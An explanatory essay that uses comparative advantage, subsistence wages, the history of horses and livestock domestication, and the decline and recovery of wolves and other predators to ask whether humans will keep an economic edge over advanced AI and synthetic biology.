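# Comparative advantage, domestication and whether humans keep an edge over advanced AI and synthetic biology

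## What is the argument, and what does comparative advantage mean?

Whether humans keep an economic edge over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on what people will still be able to sell. Most adults live on pay, and employers pay people because their work brings in at least as much as it costs. Machines do a growing part of that work for less, and organisms redesigned by engineers may take over more of it. If the two together came to do all of it for less, people would have to live on something other than wages. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) addresses the broader question of whether people will keep any advantage over their own creations that further innovation cannot erode.

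An old and fairly reassuring result in economics is that someone who is worse than a partner at every task can still gain by trading with that partner. The history of domestic animals is less reassuring. Humans kept horses in great numbers for thousands of years, then largely stopped once engines did the same work. Explaining how both can be true requires a few definitions.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

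A party has an absolute advantage in making something if it can make more of it than another party from the same resources. Opportunity cost is what a party must give up to make one more unit of something. A party has a comparative advantage in whatever it makes at a lower opportunity cost than the other party, even if the other party has an absolute advantage in everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 reports or 100 meals, and a person can produce 1 report or 5 meals.

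| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | What one meal costs | What one report costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 report | 1 meal |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 report | 5 meals |

The machine has the absolute advantage in both goods. But it gives up one report for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in cooking, and the machine has it in writing reports.

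Both sides gain from trade at any price between 0.2 and 1 report per meal. At half a report per meal, the person cooks for an hour and sells the five meals for 2.5 reports, more than the one report they could have written in that time. The machine's owner gives up 2.5 reports for the five meals. Cooking them on the machine would have taken time in which it could have written five reports. The person ends up 1.5 reports ahead and the owner 2.5.

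A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib illustrates the same logic with a weaver's workshop in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master weaver did everything better than the apprentice and about twice as fast. The apprentice still wound the bobbins all day, because winding them would have taken the master away from the loom. The article then applies this to AI, which is limited by compute (the total computing capacity available to run AI systems) as people are limited by time. A radiologist might keep talking to patients even if an AI could do it, because the same compute could be used to read thousands of scans.

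The principle goes back to 1817, when the English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, compared the labor that two countries needed to make the same goods. In his example, England needed 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needed 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Making a unit of wine therefore meant giving up about 0.89 units of cloth in Portugal and 1.2 in England. If the countries traded one unit of English cloth for one unit of Portuguese wine, England got its wine for the labor of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal got its cloth for the labor of 80 men instead of 90.

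Morales Meoqui rejects this textbook reading in *The demystification of David Ricardo's famous four numbers*, arguing that Ricardo did not intend the numbers to measure the gains from trade and that Portugal had no productivity advantage over England in the example. The modern principle holds whichever reading of Ricardo is right, because it is based on the arithmetic of opportunity cost, a form the economist Gottfried Haberler gave it in 1930.

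Ricardo assumed that capital and labor stay in their own country, and both assumptions matter a great deal when one of the traders is a machine. If capital and labor could move freely, it would be cheapest to move England's capital and workers to Portugal and make both the wine and the cloth there. People and machines share one economy, and the land and electricity that keep people alive could run machines instead. A reader's comment under the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI were a perfect substitute for people and used fewer physical resources, people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it would be more profitable to take the inputs that sustain them and make more AI labor.

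The principle also assumes that each side can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this by changing Ricardo's story so that a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still assign work by comparative advantage, because that yields the most wine and cloth, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on the dictator's wishes. Horses never agreed to trade with their owners and could not leave. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* raises the same worry with the example of a person who makes cat videos for an AI that likes them. The AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person uses on one, so it has a reason to buy the person's videos only if something already stops it from taking the energy.

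### What sets a person's pay

Writers on AI often confuse three claims: that a person is better than a machine at some task, that a person has a comparative advantage in some task, and that a person earns more than their upkeep cost, meaning the cost of keeping them alive and working, including the land and energy they use. In the example of the reports and meals, the person is better at neither task but still has a comparative advantage in cooking. So people can still have something to sell even if a machine beats them at every task. But comparative advantage does not determine whether they can live on what they earn.

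In a competitive market, a worker's pay tends toward their marginal product, the extra output gained from one more unit of labor, land or machinery. If three cooks in a kitchen make 40 meals an hour, a fourth would bring the total to 50, and each meal earns $2 after ingredients, then the fourth cook adds $20 an hour. A kitchen that paid this cook $12 would soon lose them to a rival offering $13, and rivals would gain by bidding higher until pay reached $20. The kitchen wouldn't hire a cook who insisted on $25, because it would lose $5 an hour. If the four cooks are equally skilled, none of them can get more than $20, because losing any one of them would cost the kitchen only $20 an hour. In real markets, an employer with few rivals can pay less and a strong union can win more, but competition pulls pay toward what one more worker adds, however vital the work may be as a whole.

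New machines can raise or lower that figure. An oven that let the fourth cook add 15 meals would be a complement, an input that makes another input more valuable, and it would lift the cook's pay toward $30 if the price of meals held up. A machine that cooked by itself would be a substitute, an input that replaces another. It would cap the cook's pay, because no kitchen would pay a person more than it costs to have the machine make the same meals.

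The earlier example shows how low that ceiling can go. Suppose anyone can rent the machine for $20 an hour. It cooks 100 meals in that time, so each meal costs 20 cents to cook, and a person who cooks five meals an hour can earn at most $1 an hour. If the rent falls to $2, the person can earn at most 10 cents, even though their comparative advantage in cooking has not changed. The person also pays less for cooking as a customer, but food, housing and fuel may not get cheaper, especially if the machines' owners are bidding for the same land and power. Formal models of wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, contain a similar ceiling.

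A wage can therefore exist and still be below the subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a person can live. In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2006) writes that after the internal combustion engine arrived, there was always some wage at which all of Britain's horses could have stayed in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed". *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws a parallel with people in Africa today, about 20% of whom are undernourished and 78% of whom, around a billion people, cannot afford a healthy diet. Low pay is only one cause of hunger, but the figures show that markets do not guarantee everyone a decent living.

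Some apparent disagreements shrink once we distinguish earning a wage from earning enough to live on. The essay *What about the horses* replies to critics of an earlier post, which claimed that AGI would not make human labor worthless. Two of the respondents, Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, accepted that claim as worded but added that human labor might come to be worth less than the cost of human subsistence.

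### The argument from animals

Domestication is the change of a species over generations as it adapts to living under human care or in surroundings humans have made. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines it more narrowly, by whether breeders decide which animals mate. The broader definition also includes animals that adapted to life around people before anyone bred them deliberately. Usefulness to humans has made some species extremely common. Livestock make up an estimated 62% of the total weight of the world's mammals, according to *Are AIs like animals*.

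The argument that applies this history to humans has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. People keep animals for profit because the animals supply something that people lack or can get only at greater cost.
2. When a cheaper source of that thing appears, the animals' numbers fall.
3. People drive back animals that offer them nothing and compete with them for land.
4. In the long run, AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living cells and organisms to make products or do tasks) will supply everything that humans supply, for less.
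5. Humans would then depend on property, law or affection.

This version combines the work of several writers, and no single original statement of all five premises has been found. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse as a warning to workers as early as 1966. US unemployment then rose from one business cycle to the next, which seemed to support the warning, but the rise ended after unemployment passed 10% in 1982. The closest to a full statement is *The Obsolescence of the Horse* by Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, which treats horses as a stand-in for humans under a much more capable AI. Lowenstein argues that growing human wealth and better technology raised the demand for horses for some 6,000 years. Even the early railways raised it, because goods still had to get to and from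 the station. In this account, demand fell only when machines could do almost everything a horse did. The short form of the second premise therefore needs qualifying, because a cheaper source for one of an animal's uses may not reduce its numbers if its other uses are growing.

Lowenstein attributes the collapse to opportunity cost. Land that grew feed for horses could have grown something else, and once horses earned little, the land was worth more in other uses. The premise about animals that compete for land applies the same reasoning to creatures that never earned anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, applies it to people. In a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, he denies that Ricardo's principle gave European settlers a selfish reason to trade with Native Americans and leave them their land: "Their labor wasn't necessarily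 more profitable than the land they lived on."

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the hardest to establish. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says that AI agents could become more capable than humans at essentially any task, including creative and social ones, and could copy themselves without limit. This is a strong version of part of the premise, but it concerns only absolute advantage. The premise also requires the machines to be cheaper than people once their compute, energy and land are paid for. The Econlib article disputes this, arguing that demand for compute will keep it scarce. It is also unclear what counts as the same product. One reply to the comment about perfect substitutes is that AI would have to beat people at whole jobs, not just at jobs defined too narrowly. Some customers want a human athlete, entertainer or companion, and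 for them a machine that performs as well is a different product. The premise includes synthetic biology because people also supply things with their bodies, which better software alone would not replace.

If the fourth premise did hold, who was at risk would depend on who controlled the machines. If humans owned them, the people who owned none would be at risk and would rely on the owners or the state. If no one controlled powerful AI, everyone would rely on it to respect human claims.

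People most often propose property as the protection. Humans own nearly all the capital today and could in principle live on the returns. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy held most of the capital and controlled the political system, but it lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years because most of the new wealth went to newcomers in new industries. If existing owners capture 99% of the wealth in each round of growth and independent AIs capture and keep the rest, the original owners hold about 37% after 100 rounds. If they capture half, they hold less than 1% after seven. This assumes that the owners never buy their way back into the new industries, which the essay describes as difficult but which some aristocrats presumably managed. According to the essay, almost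 all humans might still become far richer than they are now while losing control of the economy.

Law can protect people who own little. Retired people no longer produce anything for sale, yet younger workers, who could outvote or overpower them, still honor their savings and pay their pensions. *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests building on such systems, for instance with a basic income, and warns that rich countries might take most of the gains or help only their own citizens.

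The record of affection is more discouraging. People are fond of horses and still keep many of them, as Lowenstein points out, but they did not value them enough to permanently set aside the land needed to feed them all.

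## Why did people domesticate some animals and not others?

People have domesticated 14 species of large mammal and left about 150 others wild, according to *Beasts of Burden, Trade, and Hierarchy* (Link 2023), a study of how transport animals shaped early trade. The first premise of the argument from animals is that people keep them for profit because of what the animals supply. This premise concerns the 14 domesticated species, but a sound version should also explain why people passed over the rest.

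### What animals supply and what they cost

People cannot live on grass, but microbes in the stomachs of cattle, sheep and goats break it down, so a herd can produce meat and milk on slopes too steep or dry for crops. Dogs follow scents and hear strangers coming, cats kill the rodents that eat stored grain, and trained rats can find explosives. Sheep grow wool, silkworms spin silk, and bees make honey from nectar that people could not collect by hand. Oxen, horses, donkeys and camels pull and carry loads. Lueck and Torrens (2020) add in *Property rights and domestication* that keeping animals makes the food supply steadier as well as larger.

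According to *Draft animals in the world* (Starkey and Mudamburi, 2022), owners bear the purchase price, training time, feed for the dry season or winter, and either herding and fencing or the risk of theft. The land also has other uses. If V is the value of everything an animal yields in a year, C is the yearly cost of feeding and controlling it, and R is what its land would earn in the best other use, then keeping the animal is worthwhile only if V − C is greater than R.

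Suppose a cow grazes one hectare, yields $400 of milk and calves a year, and costs $250 to look after, leaving a profit of $150. The owner should keep the cow on a rocky hillside where timber would earn $40, but should plow up the pasture on a river plain where wheat would earn $300, even though the cow is profitable.

The same animal can therefore be worth keeping in one place and not another. On flood plains such as the Nile valley, the river renews the soil, so farmers can till the same fields every year and oxen are very useful. Where farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and move on, tree roots left in the soil make plowing with animals impractical. Starkey and Mudamburi think this helps explain why animal plowing spread slowly in sub-Saharan Africa. In Portugal in the late 20th century, small farmers who had not mechanized mostly worked their land with cows, which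 also gave milk and calves. Fishing crews there used oxen because they needed teams to launch boats and haul nets at least twice a day, almost every day of the year.

### Diamond's six criteria

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the physiologist and geographer Jared Diamond drew up the best-known list of what makes a large mammal suitable for domestication. A species has to meet all six of his criteria, each of which makes the animal easier to keep or useful sooner.

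| Criterion | Effect on the keeper's costs and returns | A species that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a diet people can supply | Keeps the feed bill down | Lion |
| Grows fast | Shortens the wait for a return | Elephant |
| Breeds in captivity | Saves the cost of catching replacements | Cheetah |
| Is not overly aggressive | Cuts injuries and the cost of handling | Grizzly bear |
| Does not panic easily | Allows cheaper fences and prevents deaths | Gazelle |
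| Follows a leader | Lets one herder control many animals | Bighorn sheep |

Slow growth is expensive even when feed is cheap, because the keeper has to wait longer for the money. If a keeper values $1.10 a year from now the same as $1 today, each year's delay divides the value of a sale by 1.1. An animal that sells for $1,000 after two years is then worth about $830 at the start. One that sells for the same price after 15 years is worth about $240, before subtracting the cost of 13 more years of feed.

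The diet criterion rules out most meat-eaters. Diamond's rule of thumb is that an animal turns about 10% of the weight of its food into its own weight, so raising a 1,000-pound cow takes about 10,000 pounds of corn. Raising 1,000 pounds of carnivore would take 10,000 pounds of herbivore, which would take 100,000 pounds of corn. The farmer would also have a far more dangerous animal to fence in. Many livestock do better than 10%, especially young ones of fast-growing breeds, but the losses still multiply. If each step took only three pounds of feed per pound of animal, a pound of carnivore would still take nine pounds of plant feed, compared with three for a pound of herbivore.

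Dogs and cats avoid this problem because people rarely keep them for meat. A dog that lives on scraps or a cat that lives on mice needs very little other food, and its value as a guard or mouser does not depend on its weight.

Link's statistical results depend on the assumption that no other large mammals were suitable for domestication, and Link repeats Diamond's reasons for believing this. Peoples without domesticated large mammals adopted them quickly once Europeans brought them. Several groups independently domesticated most of the 14 domesticated species, all at least 5,000 years ago, and modern attempts to domesticate more have failed. However, Starkey and Mudamburi's simplified timeline dates the domestication of llamas and dromedaries to about 4,000 years ago.

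Failed attempts are also weak evidence that a species can't be domesticated. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the animals in the largest effort to domesticate zebras died within a year without breeding. Because domestication takes many generations, they argue, such trials showed only that zebras are harder than horses to manage in captivity. Starkey and Mudamburi note that people have trained zebras, moose and African buffalo, though none came into wide use as work animals.

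People may have left zebras undomesticated because the effort wasn't worthwhile, even if domestication was possible. Those who already had donkeys would gain little from spending generations domesticating a more difficult animal. Even a domesticated species may not be worth adopting where people already have a better alternative. An American academic team recommended water buffalo for sub-Saharan Africa, but attempts to introduce them as work animals failed. The buffalo were expensive and prone to disease, and a pair of the inexpensive local cattle could till more land than a single buffalo.

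### How animals came to live with people

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder, whose scheme Link follows, describes three pathways to domestication. Only one looks much like people inspecting wild species and taking the suitable ones, which is how Diamond's list can make domestication sound.

On the directed pathway, people who already kept animals set out to domesticate another species for something it offered. Zeder tentatively suggests that horses, donkeys and both kinds of camel were domesticated this way. On the prey pathway, hunters began managing the herds they depended on to secure their supply of meat, and eventually controlled the animals' breeding. Cattle and llamas probably followed this route.

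Animal bones provide some evidence for the prey pathway. Hunters tended to kill animals of both sexes and all ages, while herders killed most males young and kept females until their best breeding years had passed. Lueck and Torrens cite evidence that the herders' pattern appeared among goats in Iraq about 10,900 years ago, roughly 1,000 years before the goats' bodies changed shape.

On the commensal pathway, animals moved toward human settlements on their own, often in search of food. Dogs, cats and pigs probably started this way. Lord and colleagues use the example of the chicken, whose wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, came to live near people when they began growing rice in dry fields. More than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Unwanted animals went through a similar process. When people in the Near East began to settle more permanently, house mice displaced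 a wild relative there, and the change reversed when people became more mobile again.

Usefulness can't be a general explanation of how domestication began, because animals on the commensal pathway came to live near people on their own. Nobody chose the first junglefowl for its eggs or meat, so the present uses of chickens are poor evidence of why their ancestors moved in. Usefulness can still explain why people later fed, protected and bred the animals already living around them, and the first premise concerns only that later stage. Animals that arrived on their own also took little effort to keep at first, since they found their own food and tolerated people. That may be part of why dogs were the first domestic animals, more than 14,000 years ago.

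### What counts as domestic

Scholars disagree about whether an animal that nobody controls can be domestic. Lord and colleagues counted 38 definitions built on 13 newly coined terms, such as "semidomestic" and "self-domestication". Many traditional definitions require humans to control an animal's feeding, safety and breeding. By that standard, the 76% to 83% of the world's dogs that live outside direct human control are not domestic.

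Other scholars define domestication as a relationship that benefits both species. Lord and colleagues reply that it is hard to show that humans benefited overall. Farming brought more food, but it also worsened people's teeth, and measles most likely came from a cattle disease.

Lueck and Torrens use ownership as the dividing line. Wild animals have weak owners or none, while domestic animals belong to someone both individually and as a herd. Lord and colleagues drop control, ownership and benefit altogether. They ask only whether a population has adapted to human-made surroundings, and they call it domestic once it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. The definitions give quite different answers:

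| | Do people control its breeding? | Does it have an owner? | Does it depend on human-made surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living village dogs | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Farm horses | Yes | Yes | No, because horse populations can live wild |
| Bed bugs | No | No | Probably |

Defining domestic animals as those that depend on people separates dependence from usefulness. People who argue from animals tend to confuse the two. Horses can sustain themselves in the wild if they have enough land, while most dogs need people nearby, whether or not anyone profits from them. Under this definition the bed bug is domestic and the horse is not, which most farmers will find odd.

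Ownership is the more helpful test for the economics of keeping animals, because an owner has a reason to compare costs and returns. Lord and colleagues' definition also applies only to nonhuman species, since it concerns surroundings that humans create. A claim that machines might domesticate people can therefore only be an analogy under that definition.

### When keeping animals pays better than hunting them

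Early people could get meat by hunting, so economists begin with the returns to hunting. Lueck and Torrens use a standard formula in which a wild population of size W grows each period by g × W × (1 − W/K), where g is the growth rate when animals are few and K is the largest population the land can support. Growth is fastest when the herd is half its maximum size. With K at 25,000 wild cattle and g at 20%, a herd of that size adds 12,500 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,250 animals each period. If hunting cost nothing, a group that controlled the territory would do best to keep the herd at that size and take 1,250 animals every period.

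The result changes if nobody controls the territory. A hunter who spares an animal gives up its meat, and another hunter may kill it the next day. *The primitive hunter culture, Pleistocene extinction, and the rise of agriculture* (Smith, 1975) uses this reasoning to examine the hypothesis that hunters wiped out mammoths, mastodons and other large animals about 10,000 years ago. These animals were easy to hunt and yielded a lot of meat, and free access gave hunters little reason to avoid waste. They also bred slowly. If the cattle in the example above grew at 5% instead of 20%, the herd could sustain a yearly kill of only about 310, and hunters who kept taking 1,250 would destroy it.

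Smith linked these extinctions to the rise of farming, which became more attractive as hunting grew less rewarding. Kumagai (2023), in *Overkill, Extinction, and the Neolithic Revolution*, finds a gap in this theory. If human numbers rise and fall with the food supply, a shortage of prey should also reduce the number of hunters. The prey can then recover, leaving people no lasting reason to farm.

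Extinction permanently removes a food source. In Kumagai's model, a few people then start to grow wild plants and get better at it with practice, until farming can support the population. This would explain why early farmers seem to have worked longer for less food than the foragers before them, because the better alternative was gone.

Kumagai tested the idea by estimating the total weight of large plant-eating mammals that each region had lost. Regions with greater losses tended to take up farming earlier, even after controlling for past climate and distance from the early centers of farming. The result depends on estimates of where the animals would have lived without human interference, and researchers still dispute how far humans caused the extinctions. Earlier work by Riahi, which Kumagai cites, found that the link between extinction and farming rises and then falls. Riahi (2024) later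 concluded that the loss of large mammals as humans spread out of Africa contributed to the economic divergence between continents.

Extinction also removed candidates for domestication. In *A Paleoeconomic Theory of Co‐Evolution and Extinction of Domesticable Animals*, Horan, Shogren and Bulte (2003) ask why early North Americans eradicated potentially domesticable animals such as horses when early Europeans did not. In their model, people invest in hunting ability according to how scarce each kind of prey is, and the prey populations respond. They find that this investment could have mattered more than the usual explanation, which is that European animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them, while American animals had not. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, not that it caused the extinctions. It does suggest that some species were not domesticated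 because hunting them had been so rewarding that people wiped them out.

Lueck and Torrens also model the shift from hunting animals to keeping them. Suppose hunters learn to confine 200 animals, of which two are docile, and kill 50 each period. Aggressive animals are harder to confine, so the keepers kill those first. The remaining 150 breed back up to 200, which raises the number of docile animals by a third each period. After eight periods the herd has only about 20 docile animals. After 14 it has about 112, and after 16 nearly all are docile. If a period lasts 30 years, the change takes about 480 years and is barely visible for most of that time.

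In this model, keepers domesticate animals without intending to. They try to spend less effort on control, and this makes control easier for their descendants. The species that was easiest to confine at the start therefore gains an early lead, which would help to explain why later herders had so little reason to start again with zebras.

### Does the first premise hold?

Pack animals do work that people can also do, so the first premise cannot mean that animals do only what people cannot. Link describes a Chinese caravan on the Silk Road in the first century AD whose oxen carried about 500 tons of goods. A man can carry about 25 kilograms for 25 kilometers a day, so moving the same goods 350 kilometers in two weeks would have taken 20,000 men. At a kilogram of food each per day, they would also have needed 280 tons of food, more than half the weight of the cargo. A camel or a horse can carry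 over 100 kilograms and graze for part of the way.

A large enough difference in cost can lead to trade that hardly anyone would otherwise attempt. Link finds that places where domesticable transport animals had once lived were about 31.5% closer to an ancient trade route, after allowing for geography, but finds no significant relationship for domesticable animals that do not carry loads. The comparison cannot prove that the animals caused the trade, but it suggests that carrying power mattered more than livestock in general.

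Whether people plow with animals also depends on cost. Starkey and Mudamburi show people in Bolivia and India pulling farm implements themselves because they have no animals to do it. The poorest people have never owned work animals because they cannot afford to buy and maintain them, and an Ethiopian saying holds that "a woman without a donkey is a donkey". As wages rise, animals take over work that people did when labor was cheap. Food+City describes a 2005 report in which agricultural scientists encouraged West African farm owners to use more animal power to offset the rising cost of hired workers.

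The premise therefore holds as a rule about cost. Even milk and silk now have industrial substitutes, so what only an animal can supply depends partly on the period and the price. An animal kept because it is cheaper is also less secure than one that does something nothing else can, because a cheaper alternative can replace it even if its work is as useful as ever.

High value does not always protect an animal. Demand in China for gelatin made from donkey skin has sharply raised the price of donkeys over the past decade or so and, according to Starkey and Mudamburi, decimated their populations. Donkeys became worth more dead than alive, and owners could not breed replacements fast enough. Some men have sold donkeys that women relied on to carry loads.

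Practical usefulness doesn't explain well why people kept pets, ritual animals and prestige animals. Archaeologists have found early chickens in Europe that people buried whole instead of eating. Diamond mentions a Mughal emperor who kept a thousand cheetahs for hunting, all caught in the wild because cheetahs rarely bred in captivity. Horses have marked high status since soon after their domestication, and owners in many countries decorate carts and yokes far beyond any practical need.

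It is better to take "profit" literally and accept that people keep some animals for other reasons. If the owner's pleasure or status counted as part of an animal's value, the premise would be true of any animal that anyone chose to keep, and so would explain nothing.

The relation also exists without people. Leafcutter ants cannot digest most of the leaves they cut, so they feed them to a fungus in their nests and eat the fungus. They remove waste and fight off a mold that attacks the crop. Whether or not this counts as trade, neither side agreed to it or calculated a profit. Colonies whose fungus returned more food than the ants used up in tending it left more descendants, so natural selection favored the kind of productive arrangement that a human owner would find by keeping accounts.

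Fuller and Denham (2022) report a similar explanation for why farming evolved separately in different species. Farming provided a more dependable food supply and reduced the time spent foraging, especially for wild protein, for which competition is fierce. The likely preconditions, similar to those for humans, were foragers that ate many foods and brought them back to a central place, and a plant or animal already suited to domestication. Leafcutter ants now depend on the fungus they farm. A young queen leaving to found a colony carries a piece of it in her mouth, and if the fungus dies, the colony usually dies too.

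## What happened to large predators, which had nothing to offer?

Wolves, lions, tigers and bears needed the same land and prey as people, killed livestock and sometimes killed people. They made poor livestock because meat-eaters take a lot of resources to feed, and people could get meat, hides and labor from other animals with fewer resources. Large predators are therefore the main test of the premise that people drive back animals that compete with them for land and offer them nothing.

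Unlike horses, wolves never did work that people could stop needing. The history of large predators shows how people treat animals that use valuable land and earn them nothing. Anyone with nothing left to sell to the owners of advanced machines would be in a similar position, since they would still need food, water and somewhere to live.

### How predators lost ground

Even on land with no other use, a wolf fails the test that applies to livestock, because it produces nothing a sheep farmer can sell and it kills the farmer's sheep.

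*Status and Ecological Effects of the World's Largest Carnivores* (Ripple, Estes and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the 31 species of carnivore that weigh 15 kilograms or more, leaving out seals and their relatives. Conflict is hard to avoid because large warm-blooded hunters need big prey and wide territories, which brings them into contact with herds. They also live at low densities and breed slowly, so their numbers recover poorly from hunting. The review attributes their decline to lost habitat, deliberate killing, lost prey and the trade in furs, trophies and traditional medicines, often in combination.

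Ripple and colleagues could compare present and historical ranges for 17 of the species. On average, these species still occupied 47% of their historical range, but the share varied widely between species.

| Species | Share of historical range still occupied, 2014 |
|---|---|
| Puma | 73% |
| Brown bear | 68% |
| Gray wolf | 67% |
| Leopard | 65% |
| Tiger | 18% |
| Lion | 17% |
| African wild dog | 10% |
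| Red wolf | Less than 1% |

These figures show where a species survives but not how many animals live there. Competition for land doesn't explain all the differences. Pumas are about as big as gray wolves but persist in places where people use the land far more intensively. Ripple and colleagues attribute this to differences in ecology and in how far people tolerate each species.

Governments paid for much of the deliberate killing of wolves, because hunters had little reason to do it unpaid. Suppose a wolf will kill $30 worth of sheep on each of ten farms during its life, and hunting it down takes $100 worth of work. No single farmer gains by hunting it, but the ten together would save $300. A bounty, a public payment for each animal killed, charges everyone a little to pay the hunter. WXPR's *Slight decline seen in Wisconsin wolf population* (2026) reports that Wisconsin paid wolf bounties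 for nearly 100 years, until 1957, and that wolves disappeared from the state.

In Smith's account, hunters killed too many mammoths because the meat belonged to whoever took it first. Wolves, by contrast, were worth so little dead that the public had to pay bounties to exterminate them. Australia also tried to keep its wild dogs, the dingoes, out of its main sheep-grazing region with a 5,500-kilometer fence.

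Some predators did have something to offer. Fur traders of the 18th and 19th centuries hunted sea otters almost to extinction for their valuable pelts. As with donkeys and the demand for their skins, the high price of the pelts endangered the species.

Living predators were also useful in ways that few people noticed. Ripple and colleagues report that deer and their relatives are, on average, nearly six times as dense in areas without wolves. In West Africa, olive baboons multiplied as lions and leopards declined. Baboons raid crops, and in some areas families keep children out of school to guard the fields. These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of predators from other differences between places, but they suggest that predators brought benefits as well as losses to farmers. The benefits were spread over a whole region and nobody could charge for them, so they gave individual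 farmers little reason to spare a wolf.

### What the weight of the world's mammals adds

Writers often illustrate human dominance by comparing the biomass, or combined weight, of different groups of mammals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) measures biomass by the carbon in the animals' bodies. It estimates 0.1 billion tonnes for livestock, 0.06 billion for humans and 0.007 billion for all wild mammals, or about 60%, 36% and 4% of the total. *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (Our World in Data, 2025) uses a 2023 study by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues and gives 59% for livestock and pets, 36% for humans and 5% for wild mammals. Wild land mammals make up only about 2% of the total.

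Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the combined weight of wild land mammals was about seven times as high before the extinctions of the last 50,000 years as it is now, though they warn that such early values are very hard to estimate. Over the same period the weight of all mammals, including people and livestock, rose about fourfold, so people and livestock gained more weight than wild mammals lost. Our World in Data attributes the increase to the energy people added through fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer and more productive crops.

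The more recent losses are weaker evidence about competition for land. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), also by Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domestic mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where the team works, puts today's figure at about 60 million. The total weight of wild land mammals fell from about 50 million tonnes to 20 million, so most of the decline was at sea, where people killed whales and seals for products from their bodies rather than to make room for farms.

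The totals show how much of the world's food now goes to people and the animals they keep, but they show little about predators in particular, which are always rare compared with their prey.

### Wolves and dogs

Wolves and dogs share an ancestor, but there are now thousands of dogs for every wolf. Gray wolves number a few hundred thousand at most. The study behind Our World in Data's figures assumes 987 million dogs, and other common estimates run from 700 million to 900 million. Together, the world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

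Dogs became useful to people and wolves did not, but that explains only part of why there are about a billion dogs. Dogs hunt, herd and guard, and some of their value as guards comes from the threat of wolves. Most dogs, though, live outside direct human control, and a village stray may do very little for anyone. It survives because people tolerate it and it eats scraps they can easily spare.

A wolf eats sheep and deer, which people want for themselves, so what an animal takes from people matters as well as what it supplies. This suggests that, for people living alongside advanced AI, the resources needed to support a human could matter as much as the value of human work.

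The time an animal has to adapt also matters. The ancestors of dogs became tolerant of people over many generations. Wisconsin's wolves faced bounties for about a century, and hunters did not spare the friendlier wolves to breed.

### How wolves and tigers came back

Wolves have since recovered in much of their former range without becoming more useful to farmers. *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Europe had over 21,500 wolves by 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier. Germany had wiped out its wolves by about 1900, but its monitoring for 2025/26 found at least 1,682, according to *Wolf monitoring* (2026) by Wild beim Wild, a Swiss group that campaigns against hunting. In Italy, fewer than 100 wolves survived the decline of the 19th and early 20th centuries. *Where the wolf roams* (Buglione, Fulgione and colleagues, 2026) credits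 the later recovery to legal protection and a better public image.

The contiguous United States has more than 6,000 wolves, not counting Idaho's, and Alaska has an estimated 7,000 to 11,000, according to ECOticias' *How many wolves are in the US* (2026). Wolves began returning to Wisconsin from Minnesota in the 1970s, and the state now has about 1,162. WXPR reports that this is close to the number researchers think the state's habitat can support.

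India's tigers have recovered too. The government banned most tiger hunting in the early 1970s and began creating tiger reserves in 1973. Its national surveys estimated about 1,400 tigers in 2006 and about 3,700 in 2022, although more thorough counting may explain part of the rise. Tigers still kill livestock and people, so Indian farmers, like French shepherds living near wolves, have little reason to want them.

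Law was the most direct cause of the wolves' recovery in Europe. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth and hunting* (Chapron, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) attributes the recovery largely to strong legal protection, which limited how many animals people killed. Some of that protection came from national law. European law allows regulated hunting of wolves in Poland, but Polish law has strictly protected them across the country since 1998, and their numbers have recovered strongly.

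Cheaper land probably helped too. *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland* lists changes in land use and migration from the countryside to cities among the reasons wolf numbers stopped falling after the 1970s. As people left marginal farms, there were fewer flocks to protect and fewer competing uses for the land. This fits the economic account of why wolves disappeared, and it means that goodwill doesn't fully explain their return.

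Tourism gave some predators a market value. Ripple and colleagues cite estimates that visitors spend $22 million to $48 million a year on wolf-related tourism in Yellowstone National Park, where the government reintroduced wolves in 1995 and 1996. Tourists pay because they like wolves, so this market value partly reflects affection. The money goes mainly to hotels and guides, while ranchers bear the loss of livestock.

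Public affection for large predators has limits. Chapron and colleagues surveyed 10,807 people in 23 European Union countries in 2022 and 2023. In every country, more people supported the recovery of large carnivores than opposed it, and rural and urban people mostly gave similar answers. Support was strong even in France, where wolves kill more than 10,000 sheep a year. But in every country except Spain and Portugal, the most common view was that wolf numbers should stay about the same. Respondents also tended to oppose hunting, which may be needed to keep the numbers level. Most people in nearly every country said they would not contact a politician to support recovery, which Chapron and colleagues think leaves policy open to influence from organized interests.

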